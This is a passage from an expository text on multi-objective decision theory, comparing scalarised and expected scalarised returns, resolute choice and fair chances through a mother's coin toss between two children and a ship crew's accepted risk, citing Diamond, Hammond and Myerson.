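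An SER agent faces the same problem if its utility applies to everything the user receives. Suppose the user of the three-action agent also gets (20, 0) from another source. The even mix brings the total to (25, 5), with a product of 125, while always taking the third action brings it to (21, 9), with a product of 189, so the agent should stop randomising. If the other source provides (1000, 1000) instead, the even mix is still best, but it raises utility by only about 0.00002 over always taking the first action, compared with 1.02 without the other source.

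The designer can settle the question formally by defining where an episode begins and what it includes. A resolute agent will then carry out the best plan for the problem as defined. If the definition leaves out something the user cares about, keeping to the plan does not correct the mistake.

### Fair chances in a single run

The mother has only one treat to give, so she can't appeal to an average over many episodes. The economist Peter Diamond used a similar example about fairness in 1967 to criticise theories that rank social policies by the expected sum of people's welfare. That sum is the same whether one person gets the benefit for certain or two people each have an even chance of it. Diamond argued that society can reasonably prefer the even chance.

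Hammond takes the opposite side in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond, 1992), where he extends his argument to social choice and arrives at an expected sum of individual welfare. On that view, tossing the coin is permissible but no better than giving the treat to Abigail.

The two positions differ on when to assess fairness. Before the toss, the children have equal chances, but afterwards one has a treat and the other has nothing. ESR scores the final distribution, which is just as unequal whoever wins, so tossing the coin scores no better than simply giving the treat to one child. SER with a concave utility scores the chances, so the toss scores higher.

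In a 1981 paper on utilitarianism and egalitarianism, Roger Myerson studied how the timing of a social decision can change it. A planner who maximises a weighted sum of people's expected welfare reaches the same decision before and after the uncertainty resolves, but a planner with a concave welfare function may not. In the three-action example, suppose each objective is one person's welfare. Before the coin toss, both people expect 5 from the even mix and only 4 from the second action, so both want the planner to toss the coin and keep to the result. After the toss, the person who is about to receive 1 wants to reopen the decision.

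Their agreement in advance is a good reason for resolute choice in a single run, but whether they agree depends on what the numbers measure. If the numbers measure money, people may dislike the risk. A person whose satisfaction is the square root of the amount is indifferent, because the coin gives an average satisfaction of (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and the second action gives √4 = 2. Anyone more averse to risk prefers the certain 4. If both people are that averse, they would reject the even mix even though it has the highest SER score.

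Applying a concave utility to expected returns is therefore most reasonable for a single run when the objectives belong to different people, each person's entry reflects how that person values risk, and fair chances matter in themselves. It is easiest to defend when the good is indivisible, as with the treat, because the result would be unequal even without the coin toss. If the good can be divided equally, the planner has to decide whether larger expected benefits justify an unequal result.

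Fair chances also explain why a branch that can no longer occur may still matter. Benjamin had an even chance only if his mother would have accepted the result had the coin landed tails. If she would have tossed again until Abigail won, the first toss was not fair, and she could not honestly say that he had his chance.

This reasoning does not extend to a single owner who wants a fast and reliable ship, because only people can have claims to a fair chance, and the owner is the only person affected by travel time and success. It could apply if the ship carried a crew who had agreed to a total risk of 12%. Under the best plan, the crew bear all of that risk on the way out. If the ship then teleports home with probability 0.8, the risk for the whole journey rises to nearly 23%, which the crew never accepted. They have a reason to insist on the indirect route even if the ship will never fly again.
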